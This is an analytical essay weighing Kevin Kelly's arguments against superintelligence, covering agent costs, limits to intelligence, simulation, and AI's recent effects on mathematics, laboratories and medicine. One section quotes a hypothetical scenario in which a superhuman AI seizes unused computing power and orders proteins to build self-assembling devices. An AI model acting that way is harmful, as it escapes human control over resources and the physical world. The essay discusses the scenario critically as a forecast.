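Failures could make long tasks expensive even if each attempt is cheap. *Agent economics* models this with an idea from Ord, that an agent's chance of success halves with each additional stretch of work, called its half-life. In a simple version, a task takes a person *t* hours, the half-life is *h* hours, and an attempt costs a fraction *c* of the human price. The chance of success is 2^(−*t*/*h*), so a firm needs 2^(*t*/*h*) attempts on average, and the agent is cheaper as long as

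*c* × 2^(*t*/*h*) < 1.

If *c* is 3%, the agent stays cheaper than a human on tasks up to about five half-lives long, at which point it needs 32 attempts and costs 96% of the human price. Halving the price of an attempt extends this limit by only one half-life, while doubling the half-life doubles it. So for long tasks, reliability matters much more than cheap computing. The formula assumes that checking the work is free and that each attempt starts from scratch, but usually neither is true.

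Estimates from business differ on whether AI costs less than human labor. Zhao (赵), in *Agent经济学拐点*, reports an investor's estimate from August 2026 that an agent operating a computer costs $6 to $8 an hour, compared with about $10 for outsourced workers in India and $30 to $45 for American back-office staff. The investor's firm backs AI companies, so the comparison may favor the agents. Landymore (2026), in *Bosses Are Blowing More Money on AI Agents*, reports that a few months earlier a vice president at the chipmaker Nvidia had said his team's computing cost far more than its employees. This doesn't show that the machines cost more per task, since the team may be getting much more done.

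Having people check an AI's work can cost more than running the AI. EconoTimes' *McKinsey Estimates Human Review Makes Up Most Variable Costs* (2026) reports the consultancy's estimates for an agent that handles a customer-service task at a bank. Human oversight accounts for 70% to 75% of the variable cost and the model's processing for 20% to 25%, so halving the cost of processing would reduce the variable cost by only 10% to 13%.

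## Does intelligence have a limit, and is it near the human level?

Kelly's fourth claim is that intelligence is finite and that its limit may be at the human level or only a little above it. Spending more money could not remove this limit, unlike the limit set by cost. He supports the idea of a limit with an analogy from physics, but he only asks questions about where the limit is, such as "what evidence do we have that the limit is not us?"

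### Are all physical quantities finite?

Speed is the best example among the four quantities in Kelly's analogy (temperature, space, time and speed), because no signal can travel faster than light, which moves at 299,792 kilometres a second in a vacuum. Temperature also has a lower limit, −273.15 °C.

His other examples are weaker. Physicists have not proven that temperature has a maximum. Their theories stop working at about 10^32 degrees, but that may be a limit of the theories rather than of temperature itself. Astronomers can see only a finite part of the universe, but their measurements are compatible with infinite space. The Big Bang was about 13.8 billion years ago, but time may have no end.

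Whether a quantity has a limit can also depend on how people measure it. As a particle approaches the speed of light, its energy grows without bound, so its motion has a limit when measured by speed but not when measured by energy. Measures of intelligence differ in the same way. Scores on Legg and Hutter's universal measure cannot exceed 1, while chess ratings have no built-in maximum.

A better argument that intelligence is finite starts from hardware. A computer with *n* bits of memory has 2^*n* possible states, so it can hold only finitely many programs. For any given task, at least one of those programs must do as well as any other. More memory would raise that limit, but the matter and energy within reach are probably finite. So Kelly is very likely right that every real mind has a limit.

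Some of the people Kelly was criticising had already said that intelligence has a limit. Chalmers, who sat on the 2017 Asilomar panel that Kelly cites, wrote in *The Singularity* (2010) that if current physics is correct, neither speed nor intelligence can grow for ever. He expected machines to approach the physical limits, and saw little reason to think that human minds were close to them.

Kelly also says that belief in an infinite scale of intelligence is central to the idea that AI will keep improving itself. But AI could improve itself for a long time if the limit were finite but far above where it started. If each generation of machines were 10% better than the last, 49 generations would be enough for a hundredfold gain.

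### Where might the limit be?

Nothing can travel faster than light, but machines can travel far faster than people. The fastest sprinters reach about 12 metres a second. NASA's Parker Solar Probe has reached about 192 kilometres a second, which is 16,000 times faster but only about 0.06% of the speed of light. Knowing that speed has a limit would not have helped anyone guess how much faster than a person a machine could go.

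Kelly partly answers his own question. He says that calculators and search engines already exceed us at arithmetic and at certain kinds of memory, so human ability is not the limit in those areas. He also believes that human intelligence evolved for survival on one planet. If so, it would be odd for it to have reached the maximum in theoretical physics, for example.

People also differ too much for "us" to mark a single level. Even if no machine could exceed the best human performance ever achieved in each ability, a machine that matched it in both mathematics and diplomacy would still outperform everyone alive, unless trade-offs between skills made such a machine impossible.

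Russell includes the argument that no physical quantity can be infinite among those that "hardly merit refutation", though he doesn't attribute it to Kelly. He is right that finiteness alone is no reason to dismiss superintelligence. But his remark doesn't address the suggestion that humans are already at the limit, which would make superintelligence impossible if true. He comes closer to addressing it when he discusses a report in which other AI researchers wrote that superhuman robots were probably not even possible. He asks what evidence there could be that no physically possible arrangement of atoms outperforms the human brain. Kelly asks the reverse question, and neither man offers evidence when he asks his.

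### Why aren't brains bigger or faster?

Chalmers argues that it would be surprising if evolution had recently happened to reach an upper limit on intelligence in humans. Brains as large as ours have existed for only a few hundred thousand years.

In *There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive*, Kaura gives more specific reasons why human brains may have stopped growing. A larger brain would need more energy, produce more heat, and have to fit through the birth canal, which can't widen much in an animal that walks on two legs. Smaller, more densely packed neurons seem to help with complex information because signals have less far to travel. But human cortical neurons are already close to the size at which their ion channels, the tiny gates that set off a signal, would open at random and make them misfire. The long connections between distant regions, which seem to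 matter for general intelligence, also require a lot of resources.

This supports a modest version of Kelly's suggestion, that brains made of neurons may be fairly near their own maximum. But most of the reasons, such as the size of the birth canal and the body's limited energy supply, don't apply to computers. Computers do have to get rid of heat and move signals over distances, and Kaura accepts that silicon minds would also have limits, though much higher ones.

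Anissimov's *Think Twice* lists the advantages of digital hardware, partly by quoting a paper by Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon. Nerve fibres carry signals at 75 metres a second at most, so a signal would take at least a second to cross a brain 75 metres long. Light in an optical fibre would cover that distance in less than half a microsecond, so a machine could be that large without becoming slow.

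Anissimov also compares neurons, which fire about 200 times a second, with chips that run at two billion cycles a second. He imagines a mind running ten million times faster than ours, which would experience in about two hours as much time as has passed since the founding of Rome. The comparison overstates the speed of chips, because a chip does far less in one cycle than billions of neurons do by firing at once. The Fudan brain model, for example, ran 120 times slower than a real brain.

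His point about serial depth is stronger. A quick act of thought takes at most about a second, and neurons are so slow that they can complete only about 100 steps in a row in that time. Some calculations need many more steps, which can't be done in parallel. Repeatedly squaring a number is one example, because each step needs the previous result. A person with pencil and paper can go past 100 steps, but only slowly.

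A machine that thinks no faster than we do would still have an advantage because it can be copied and edited. If a program becomes 10% better at its job, it can replace every other copy, while training a surgeon improves only that surgeon. Engineers could also change one setting in a thousand copies and keep whichever worked best, but nobody can run such precise, repeatable experiments on a living brain. Both advantages would remain if Kelly were right about the limit, because neither requires any single copy to be smarter than a person.

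### When would more speed give better answers?

Chalmers treats speed and intelligence as separate, so a faster mind is not smarter unless something else changes. In practice, speed often improves an answer when there is a deadline and extra steps help. A chess player with an hour to think will usually beat an equally good player with a minute.

How much a speedup helps depends on how quickly the work grows with the size of the problem. The table shows how much larger a problem could be solved in the same amount of time with Anissimov's ten-million-fold speedup.

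| How the work grows | Largest problem the faster mind can handle |
|---|---|
| In proportion to the number of items | 10 million times as many items |
| With the square of the number of items | About 3,160 times as many items |
| Doubles with each extra item | 23 more items |

Checking every combination of items is a problem of the last kind. If a mind could check all the combinations of 40 items in a day, the faster one could check all the combinations of 63 items in that time. It would need a cleverer method to do much better.

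Speed also doesn't help when the answer depends on information nobody has, or when a mind uses a bad method and would reach the same wrong answer sooner.

### Limits that apply to machines too

Physics limits how much computing anyone can get from a given amount of energy. Landauer's limit says that erasing one bit of information takes at least

*E* = *kT* ln 2

joules, where *T* is the temperature and *k* is Boltzmann's constant, which relates temperature to energy. At room temperature, one joule could erase about 3 × 10^20 bits. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) assumes that an arithmetic operation erases about ten bits, so the limit is about 3 × 10^19 operations per joule. Chips manage about 10^13, which leaves room for a three-million-fold improvement. A technique called reversible computing, which avoids erasing bits, might go further.

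The human brain runs on about 20 watts. If Carlsmith's estimate of 10^15 operations per second is right, the brain performs about 5 × 10^13 operations per joule. That would make it five times as efficient as the chips, but about 600,000 times less efficient than Landauer's limit allows.

Forethought estimates that effective computing power could grow by a factor of 10^23: 10^12 from better software, 10^6 from better chips, and 10^5 from running more chips on solar power collected on Earth. Forethought calls this a rough note, and the software figure is especially uncertain. For that figure, Forethought guesses that training GPT-6 would take 10^29 operations, compared with 10^24 for a human lifetime of learning, and treats the operations as equally useful. If a model got equally good with less computing, there would be less room for software to improve.

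Computing power also doesn't translate directly into ability. Even with 10^23 times as much computing power, a search through combinations could handle only 76 more items. No amount of computing power would produce a general method for telling which programs will eventually stop, since Turing proved that there isn't one.

A commenter on Kaura's post, who had a background in statistics, raised two more ordinary limits. One concerns sorting a list by comparing pairs of items. Each comparison has two possible results, so *m* comparisons can tell apart at most 2^*m* arrangements. A list of *N* items has *N*! possible arrangements, where *N*! means 1 × 2 × 3 and so on up to *N*. Sorting it can therefore take at least

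log₂(*N*!)

comparisons, which is about 18.49 million for a list of a million items. Merge sort, a method that dates from 1945, never needs more than 18.95 million. Even a superintelligence could improve on that worst case by only about 2.5%.

The proof of this limit doesn't apply, however, to a postal worker who puts letters into pigeonholes by postcode, because the worker never compares two letters. A clever person or machine can't break a mathematical limit, but can sometimes avoid it by finding an easier problem that serves the same purpose.

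The other limit the commenter gives is noise in data. Suppose someone wants to estimate how often a coin lands heads. If the coin is fair, the typical error after *n* flips is 0.5/√*n*, or 5 percentage points after 100 flips and half a point after 10,000. A better statistician with the same flips and no other information about the coin can't reliably make a more accurate estimate.

All these limits apply to people too, so they support Kelly's suggestion only for tasks that people already do nearly as well as possible.

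### How far above us are the best game programs?

Games are useful here because people and programs can play the same game and we can compare their scores. The gap between those scores varies greatly from game to game.

| Game | Possible positions | The best people compared with the best known play |
|---|---|---|
| Noughts and crosses | 5,478 | Equal |
| Draughts | About 5 × 10^20 | Very close |
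| Chess | About 10^44 | About 700 rating points behind |
| Go | About 10^170 | About 1,500 rating points behind |

A careful adult never loses at noughts and crosses, so no machine can do better. At draughts, the American champion Marion Tinsley lost fewer than ten games in more than 40 years of play. In 2007 computer scientists proved that draughts ends in a draw if both sides play perfectly. So people can play at or near the limit, but they seem to fall further short of it as games become more complicated, at least in these games.

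In chess, a player who is *d* rating points behind an opponent can expect to score

1 / (1 + 10^(*d*/400))

points per game, where a win counts as 1 and a draw as half. Magnus Carlsen's peak rating, the highest any human has reached, was 2882. The free program Stockfish is at about 3600 on lists kept by computer chess enthusiasts, so Carlsen could expect fewer than two points from 100 games. A strong club player could expect about the same against Carlsen. The comparison is approximate because the lists rate programs mainly by their games against other programs.

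The gap in Go is wider. DeepMind gave its 2017 program AlphaGo Zero a rating of 5185, when the best humans were at around 3650. An earlier version had already won 60 online games in a row against leading professionals, finishing a few days before the Asilomar panel met. So when Kelly asked for evidence that the limit is not us, there was already some, at least in Go.

*We're Finding Out What Humans are Bad At* asks whether Stockfish would crush Carlsen because computers are very good at chess or because people are bad at it. Goldfeder and colleagues say Carlsen is good only by human standards. Chess appears to have a ceiling, and the best programs may be near it. They draw so often from the normal starting position that tournament organisers make them begin from positions that favour one side. If so, chess has the kind of limit Kelly describes, but it is far above the human level.

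These results are much weaker evidence about wider abilities. In a conversation published as *Is Superintelligence Impossible?* (Brockman, 2019), Chalmers said that DeepMind's game programs had exceeded humans in "one very limited dimension". Chilson and Schwitzgebel warn against inferring broad ability from excellence at one type of task.

Chess also suits machines unusually well because it has fixed rules and no hidden information, and a program can practise against itself. *Lab vs. Life* reports that DeepMind's AlphaZero became better at chess than any human in history after three hours of training, whereas self-driving cars took many years because engineers had to test them on real roads. Mathematics shares some of chess's advantages, since a computer can check a proof, and AI systems have recently settled conjectures that people had been unable to settle for decades.

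### Where might people already be close to the limit?

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan distinguishes between tasks limited by computation, such as chess, tasks limited by knowledge, such as medical research, and tasks with inherent limits, such as writing. He argues that "most tasks aren't like chess". If he is right, a machine could have far more computing power than a person and still be only slightly better at many jobs.

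Forecasting is a good test, because some events may be unpredictable for everyone. *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* discusses a study of prediction markets, where people bet on future events. The markets' typical errors were only 3% smaller than those of simple statistical models when predicting sports, and 6% smaller when predicting films. The models may already have been close to the best anyone could do, but the essay puts the odds at about 70 to 30 against that.

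Narayanan and his co-author Sayash Kapoor had predicted that AI would not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting or persuasion. *AI is Not Normal Technology* replies that events have refuted these predictions or soon will. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes a round of the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting tournament, in which humans came first and second and an AI third, and calls the result a statistical dead heat. Two humans who had finished in the top ten were in the top ten again partway through the next cup, and so were two AIs. So AIs have caught up with the best human forecasters, but it is too early to say whether they will become much better. If they don't, that would be some evidence of a limit near the human level.

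Chollet argues more generally for such a ceiling. Towell's *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar* quotes a post in which Chollet defines intelligence as a conversion ratio, or how efficiently a mind turns experience into knowledge it can apply elsewhere. Chollet compares improving it to making a ball rounder rather than a tower taller, and Towell takes him to mean that people are already quite round. Chollet adds that people can get most of a machine's advantages in speed and memory from external tools.

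Towell objects that a notebook can store 500 variables, but its owner can still think about only seven or so at once and may miss patterns that involve all 500. His example is protein folding, which AlphaFold solved after people had struggled with it for decades. But people built AlphaFold, so the example rather supports Chollet's point about tools.

Even if Chollet is right about efficiency, a less efficient learner can perform better. In its three hours of training, AlphaZero played about 15 million games against itself, far more than anyone could play in a lifetime. It learned much less from each game than Carlsen does but still became the better player.

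## Can thinking alone speed up discovery?

AlphaZero could play millions of practice games in hours because chess needs only a computer, but most research needs more than that. Kelly's fifth claim is that intelligence is only one factor in progress, so even a very clever machine may have to wait weeks for cells to grow or years for engineers to build a reactor. He calls the opposite belief thinkism, a word he introduced in his September 2008 post.

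### Nanotechnology within days

The post attacked an online essay from the Singularity Institute, which later renamed itself MIRI. Kelly's post on The Technium quotes the institute's account of what might happen once a smarter-than-human AI appears on the internet:

1. Within hours, the AI takes over all the unused computing power online.
2. A few hours later, it solves the protein folding problem for artificial proteins, so it can design molecules that fold into the shapes it wants.
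3. It emails rush orders to a dozen laboratories that make such molecules.
4. Two days later, FedEx delivers the proteins. When mixed, they assemble themselves into a tiny device that responds to sound and can build more advanced devices.

The scenario includes some physical work, and even time for delivery, but it assumes that nothing fails. The proteins fold as predicted and the device works the first time, so nobody has to find out what went wrong with earlier versions. Kelly found the same assumption in another line of the institute's essay, which said that even humans could probably solve the difficulties if they had hundreds of years to think about them.

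One step of the scenario has since partly come true. By 2020, AlphaFold could predict the shapes of many natural proteins about as accurately as laboratories could measure them, and researchers now use AI to design new proteins. Nobody has turned those designs into a device that builds other devices.

Kelly gave three examples of problems that thought can't solve by itself, and he used them again in 2017. He said a machine could read every paper on ageing without learning how cells age, because scientists haven't collected the data. He also said no machine could produce a working fusion reactor in a day by thinking about past experiments. (Both versions refer to past "fission" experiments, presumably by mistake.) His third example was that physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider.

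The Large Hadron Collider, near Geneva, started up on 10 September 2008, and nine days later a faulty electrical connection put it out of action for 14 months. Kelly published his post ten days after the accident. The collider's most famous discovery supports his argument, because theorists proposed the Higgs boson in 1964 but experiments didn't find it until 2012. Still, "nothing new" is a slight exaggeration, because the theorists had a new and correct idea without the collider, although they couldn't know it was correct. A more careful engineer might also have spotted the bad connection, so thought could have saved some of that time.

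### What changed in 2017

The 2017 essay leaves out the institute's scenario and the reassurance at the end of the 2008 post, where Kelly told readers they could relax. He instead argues against the belief that a "near-infinite intelligence" could quickly solve our major problems, but doesn't quote anyone who holds it.

In 2008, Kelly wrote that a super AI would "hopefully" make discovery significantly faster. He also conceded a little more in 2017, writing that AI would "certainly" do so, partly by asking questions that no human would ask. In both versions, he denies that discoveries will follow in "the minute, hour, day or year" after a smarter-than-human AI appears. Few people would dispute this for the first minute, but it is more doubtful for the first year, since many experiments take less than a year.

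Kelly still expects gradual change. Gilman (2026), in *Immanentizing the Eschaton, Nerd Edition*, describes a podcast conversation in which Kelly said a singularity is visible only in retrospect, and gave the invention of language as an example. Kelly ended his 2008 post with a similar prediction that people would one day realise the singularity had already happened, without the immortality and personal nanotechnology they had expected. Such a prediction is hard to test, because nothing people see at the time could count against it.

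### Can simulations replace experiments?

Kelly's main addition in 2017 was an argument about simulation. If real experiments are slow, an AI could try to simulate them instead. Kelly agrees that simulating atoms and cells will speed up research by showing which experiments are most worth doing. But he argues that a simulation can run faster than the real thing only if it leaves something out, and that a complete simulation would be slower than reality.

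The figures for a single protein support Kelly. To simulate one in atomic detail, a computer calculates the forces on every atom, moves each atom a tiny distance, and repeats. Each step covers about two femtoseconds (millionths of a billionth of a second), so simulating one second takes about 5 × 10^14 steps. A good graphics chip can simulate roughly one microsecond a day for a small protein, so a full second would take a million days, or more than 2,700 years. Even a computer ten million times faster would need 2.4 hours, and a human cell contains billions of proteins.

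A simulation can be useful without being complete. Astronomers can predict eclipses centuries ahead with a model that ignores the Moon's rocks, craters and colour. Kelly says everything real makes some difference, which may be true, but most of those differences are too small to affect the prediction. The difficulty is knowing what to leave out. Biologists don't know this for an ageing cell, and they will need experiments to find out.

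Anissimov's reply to the 2008 post makes a similar point. *Think Twice* accepts that real experiments must check a model, but notes that a machine can then reuse, at full speed, whatever has passed the test. Engineers design bridges this way, by calculating from known laws instead of building trial bridges. So Kelly's objection to simulation is a good one in fields where people know little, but it weakens as they learn more.

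### Discoveries that came late

*Think Twice* asks how much data a mind needs to reach a conclusion, and whether experiments could go faster than they do now.

Anissimov's discussion of data begins with discoveries that people could apparently have made much earlier. He says the ancient Egyptians, Greeks and Romans had all the technology they needed for a hot-air balloon, but the first one on record flew in 1783. Lenses are at least 2,700 years old, yet nobody saw a cell through a microscope until the 1660s. Someone in the Greek world built the Antikythera mechanism, an astronomical calculator with about 30 bronze gears, around 100 BC, and more than 1,400 years passed before anyone made anything as complex. An Indian text described inoculation against smallpox long before Edward Jenner developed his vaccine in 1796. Anissimov thinks the right genius could have put these pieces together centuries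 sooner.

Some of the examples are shaky. Anissimov dates the Indian text to about 750 BC, but it probably comes from the eighth century AD, which would cut the delay from about 2,550 years to little more than 1,000. Ingredients that were missing at the time are also easy to overlook. Anissimov himself suggests that Indian doctors may have needed to know about cells, and that ancient Greece may have been too small or unstable to go on making complex gears. Jenner also had to run an experiment, in which he gave a boy cowpox, waited several weeks, and then exposed him to smallpox to see whether he was immune. The examples show that a shortage of ideas can delay progress for a very long time, but they don't show that an idea is enough.

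Kelly himself later gave a better example in *Without a theory of intelligence* (2026), which argues that progress in science comes from new tools and says that the microscope "quickly" led to germ theory. But Antonie van Leeuwenhoek saw bacteria in 1676, and Robert Koch didn't show that one of them causes anthrax until 1876. Microscopes improved a great deal in those 200 years, but for much of that time people could see germs and hadn't worked out what they did.

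### How much can a mind infer from very little?

Anissimov thinks a better mind would need less data. He cites a study in which half the participants recognised Napoleon in a portrait of 6 × 7 pixels, which contains about 168 bits of information. In another experiment by the neuroscientist Pawan Sinha, people picked out three quarters of the faces in a set of mixed pictures, each 12 × 14 pixels.

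The Napoleon result is less remarkable than it looks. Identifying one person out of a million takes only

log₂(1,000,000) ≈ 20

bits, so 168 bits could be plenty. The participants already knew what Napoleon looked like, and the tiny picture only had to tell them which face to remember. Someone who had never seen him could not have named him from a perfect portrait. By analogy, a machine that had read all of science might need only a few new observations to choose between existing theories. It would still be stuck if nobody had recorded the facts that mattered, and Kelly says that this is the situation with ageing.

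*Think Twice* makes a more interesting argument about method. People learned more from each new observation after they adopted the scientific method. Anissimov suggests that there may be other, equally useful ways of thinking that humans have missed. Nobody can rule this out or say how much faster it would make research.

### Better and faster experiments

Anissimov then lists four ways to speed up experiments: run each one faster, use less material, run many at once, and choose the most informative ones. He describes a laboratory machine that tests 1,536 compounds at a time, using 23 nanolitres of each, and imagines warehouses full of such machines. He suggests that a superintelligence might learn as much from ten experiments as people learn from a thousand.

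Running experiments in parallel saves a lot of time when they don't depend on one another. If a thousand compounds each need a week-long test, one machine would take about 19 years to test them in turn, while a thousand machines would take a week. But if every test depends on the result of the previous one, the extra machines save no time. They also can't shorten an individual test. Laboratory mice live for two or three years, so a study of whether a drug extends their lives takes about as long with ten thousand mice as with fifty.

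A different experiment could avoid this problem. A blood test that reliably measured how fast a mouse was ageing could give an answer in weeks, although researchers would first have to check it against mice that had lived out their lives. Anissimov also suggests an easier goal. He says doctors may not need to understand ageing fully, or keep every cell young, if they can repair the damage faster than it builds up.

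His historical evidence is the Second World War, when he estimates that innovation was three or four times faster than before. He credits more money, more scientists, greater motivation and closer teamwork, and says that an AI could have all of these if it gathered resources and copied itself. But more than 90% of the cost of the Manhattan Project, which developed the atomic bomb, went on building plants and producing the explosive material. The project needed both the physicists and the plants, which is evidence for Kelly.

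### How much faster would research go?

Suppose a project takes ten years, with four years of thinking and six of experiments. If a machine thinks *s* times faster and divides the time spent on experiments by *c*, the project goes faster by a factor of

10 / (4/*s* + 6/*c*).

The table shows a few possibilities, with times in years.

| | Thinking | Experiments | Total | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
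| People today | 4 | 6 | 10 | 1 |
| Thinking ten times faster | 0.4 | 6 | 6.4 | 1.6 |
| Instant thinking | 0 | 6 | 6 | 1.7 |
| Instant thinking, a tenth of the experiment time | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 17 |
| The same, except for one two-year study that nobody can shorten | 0 | 2.4 | 2.4 | 4.2 |

Faster thinking soon stops helping if the experiments take as long as before. Under Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, speeding up one part of a job can never save more time than that part took. The last row shows how much one slow study can matter.

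Kelly and Anissimov could both accept these sums. They disagree about *c*, the factor by which a machine could cut the time spent on experiments. Kelly gives no figure, but he writes as if *c* were small in most fields. If ten experiments replaced a thousand, as in Anissimov's example, and the time spent on them fell in proportion, *c* would be about 100. If thinking were also instant, the project would go 167 times faster and take about three weeks.

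Kelly would be right that results take time whether the project took three weeks or six years. "Significantly accelerated, but not instant" covers almost everything in between, which makes his position easy to defend but not very informative about what a superintelligence could do.

### Amodei's marginal returns to intelligence

In October 2024, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, treated the subject more carefully in *Machines of Loving Grace*. He compares intelligence to the pilots in an air force, who are not much use without planes. He suggests asking how much a little more intelligence would help with a given task, and how soon, which he calls the marginal return to intelligence. He imagines millions of copies of an AI that is smarter than Nobel Prize winners in most fields and works 10 to 100 times faster than people. He doesn't think they would transform the world in days, but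 he finds it equally implausible that they would add very little.

Amodei lists five things that could hold such an AI back:

- the speed of the outside world, including cells, animals and people;
- a lack of data;
- complexity that makes some things unpredictable;
- human constraints, such as laws and habits;
- the laws of physics.

His examples about speed and data are much the same as Kelly's. He doubts that superintelligent particle physicists would do far better than today's physicists without a bigger accelerator.

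A small calculation supports his point about complexity, which differs from Kelly's. In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially. If the error in a forecast doubles every day, measuring the starting conditions 1,000 times more accurately extends the forecast by only about ten days, because 2^10 is 1,024.

Amodei expects AI to speed up biology about tenfold, fitting 50 to 100 years of progress into 5 to 10. He reasons that more than half of the progress in biology comes from perhaps one major discovery a year, usually of a new tool or technique. A small number of researchers make these discoveries, often the same people repeatedly, which suggests skill matters more than luck or lengthy experiments. He also thinks most of these discoveries don't depend on one another, so many teams could look for them at once.

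His best example is CRISPR, a bacterial defence system that scientists adapted for editing genes. It had been known since the 1980s, but he says people took another 25 years to realise what they could do with it. This is stronger evidence than the balloon, because the gap is recent and well documented. But scientists needed both thought and experiments to close it. In the 2000s, some compared DNA databases and noticed, without new laboratory work, that parts of CRISPR matched the genes of viruses. In 2007 a team had to infect yoghurt-making bacteria with viruses to confirm that CRISPR protects bacteria against them.

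Kelly and Amodei both think that progress depends heavily on tools. Kelly treats this as a reason to expect less from intelligence, whereas Amodei thinks intelligence helps most in inventing tools. He adds that limits may loosen over time. For example, a clever enough biologist might find a way to learn from cells in a dish what now takes experiments on live animals. In the formula, *c* could start small and grow.

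*Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (2024), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, agrees with much of Amodei's essay but predicts slower progress. It argues that human imperfections, institutions and laws hold things back more than Amodei allows. Kelly says almost nothing about institutions and laws in his 2017 essay, and including them could have strengthened his case for slow progress.

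### Mathematics

Mathematics is the best place to look for results from thinking alone, because a proof needs no laboratory. In October 2026, OpenAI published hundreds of AI-written papers on open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the model had worked on about 4,000 problems and produced 372 results. Of these, 63% fully solved the problem and another 27% solved special cases. Each result took about three hours of computing on average and cost very roughly $100 to $1,000. About 42% of the results came with a complete proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

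If the failed attempts also took three hours each, all 4,000 would take 12,000 hours, or about 16 months of continuous work. But a company can run many copies of a model at once, so with enough chips the whole job could take an afternoon.

Later that month, OpenAI announced a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. Its models had found the proof on 18 October and formalized it in Lean the next day. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, with help from the company's internal Claude models.

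djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, counted how many of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics had recently fallen. The answer was 32 in six months, more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025. The previous record for a single year was four. An annual rate of 64 is 16 times that record and at least 70 times the earlier average. It can't last long on this list, which has only 68 problems left.

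These results contradict Kelly's broadest statements. He wrote that problems need "far more than just intelligence", but these problems needed little besides thinking and computing power. The results also show that a discovery can take only hours. His argument about experiments is unaffected, since all his examples came from the natural sciences. The model also made no progress on about 90% of the problems that OpenAI gave it. Those problems required no slow experiments, so it presumably needed more or better thinking.

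Using the results may take longer. In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Aaronson (2026) says he knows of no direct practical use for any of them yet. One is a faster algorithm for the Fourier transform, a basic tool for analysing signals, but the theoretical saving on a billion data points is far less than a billionth. He has no doubt that mathematicians would find practical uses for some of the new ideas once they understood them.

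People could be slow to understand what an AI discovers. In *Science After Super Intelligence* (Nautilus, 2026), Christopher Kempes and David Krakauer imagine an alien species that arrives on Earth already knowing everything scientists hope to discover. People might take generations to learn what it knew. In *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*, Collas (2026) goes further, calling proofs the "residue" of mathematics and human understanding its real product. If he is right, AI has sped up proving theorems much more than it has sped up mathematics as a whole.

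Human learning also takes calendar time, though Kelly doesn't mention it. But people can choose whether to wait for it. Aaronson points out that they could let AI understand and apply the discoveries as well, although he would rather keep humans at the centre. An engineer can use a theorem without following its proof, so the delay will probably matter less for technology than for mathematicians.

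### Laboratories

AlphaFold shows how much thinking can achieve once the data exist. DeepMind trained it on about 170,000 protein structures from a public archive that opened in 1971. Measuring one structure often took a laboratory months or years. By 2022, DeepMind had released predicted structures for about 200 million proteins, more than 1,000 times as many as AlphaFold was trained on.

Kelly is right that AlphaFold could not have learned protein shapes by thought alone, because it relied on half a century of experiments. But those experiments contained far more information than people had been able to extract. Proteins were a favourable case, since scientists had measured a great many of them and stored the results in a standard form. No comparable data exist for ageing, where a single human case can take 80 years to record.

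AI has also begun to direct experiments. In February 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported that GPT-5 had designed experiments for a robotic laboratory that makes proteins without living cells. The system tested more than 36,000 mixtures and reduced the cost of making a protein by 40%. If each reaction took four hours, running them one after another would have taken more than 16 years. The reactions went no faster, but robots ran them in large batches, and GPT-5 used the results of one batch to plan the next. This is what Anissimov had in mind when he wrote about running experiments in parallel and choosing them well.

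Checking results can be harder to automate than running experiments, and a laboratory that produces results faster than anyone can check them is not making discoveries at the same rate. In 2023, researchers in Berkeley, California, reported that in 17 days their robotic A-Lab had made 41 of the 58 new materials it attempted. Other chemists re-examined the data and concluded that it had made none. They thought that most of the 41 were disordered versions of known compounds, which the lab's automatic analysis had failed to recognise.

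### Medicine

Kelly's argument is strongest in medicine, because researchers have to test new drugs on people. On 9 September 2026, Insilico Medicine gave the first patient a dose of rentosertib in a Phase 3 trial, usually the last stage before approval. The drug treats a disease that scars the lungs. Insilico used AI to choose the protein the drug acts on and to design the molecule. The trial's lead investigator expects approval to take three to four years if things go well.

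Insilico has said it took about 18 months to go from choosing the protein to naming a candidate drug in February 2021. If approval comes on schedule, testing will have taken eight and a half to ten years. Even if the AI had designed the drug instantly, patients would get it at most 18 months sooner, a speed-up by a factor of less than 1.2, compared with 1.7 in the invented example.

The slow biology that Kelly describes takes up only part of that time. In an earlier trial, 71 patients took the drug or a placebo for just 12 weeks. Companies also spend years raising money, recruiting patients, analysing results and getting permission for the next stage. Amodei complains that bureaucracy and regulation add unnecessary delay to trials. AI could help with some of the companies' work, but it can't change the regulations.

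AI could also help by choosing better drugs to test. About nine in ten drugs that enter human trials never reach the market, so companies test roughly ten for each one that succeeds. If half succeeded, companies would need to test only two, even if each trial took as long as before. We can't tell from rentosertib whether AI will improve the odds this much, since it is only one drug and hasn't finished its trials.

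The Covid-19 vaccines show how much people can shorten testing when they try. Moderna settled the design of its vaccine on 13 January 2020, two days after the virus's genome became public. American regulators authorised it on 18 December, about 11 months later. The previous record for a new vaccine was about four years, for mumps in the 1960s. Because the design took only two days, a superintelligence could have saved at most two days on that step.

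The vaccine took only 11 months mainly because companies overlapped the stages of testing and governments paid for manufacturing before anyone knew whether it worked. The outbreak also helped by producing infections quickly. Moderna's main trial had about 30,000 volunteers, and its first results came after 95 of them had caught Covid-19, 90 of them in the placebo group. If the virus had been rarer, those infections would have taken longer to occur, and nobody could have sped them up by thinking.

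## Is AI improving exponentially, and can it improve itself?

People who expect an intelligence explosion think AI could speed up its own development far more than it can speed up medicine. Most AI experiments run on computers, so researchers don't have to wait for patients, and the AI they produce could do the next round of research.

Kelly says that the resources people put into AI grow exponentially, but its performance does not. He also says that thinking about intelligence isn't enough to create more of it.

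### Kurzweil's email

Kelly defines exponential growth as a doubling in power "on some regular interval". When he asked Kurzweil for evidence of it, Kurzweil replied by email that AI improves by levels, and that each new level takes an exponential improvement in both computing and algorithms. Because both were improving exponentially, he expected new levels at a steady rate. He was still comfortable with his forecast that AI would match the human neocortex by 2029.

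Kelly took this to mean that the effort is exploding while the output rises one level at a time, which he called "almost the opposite" of an intelligence explosion. This is a fair reading of the email. If each level takes ten times as much effort as the last, and effort grows tenfold every three years, a new level arrives every three years.

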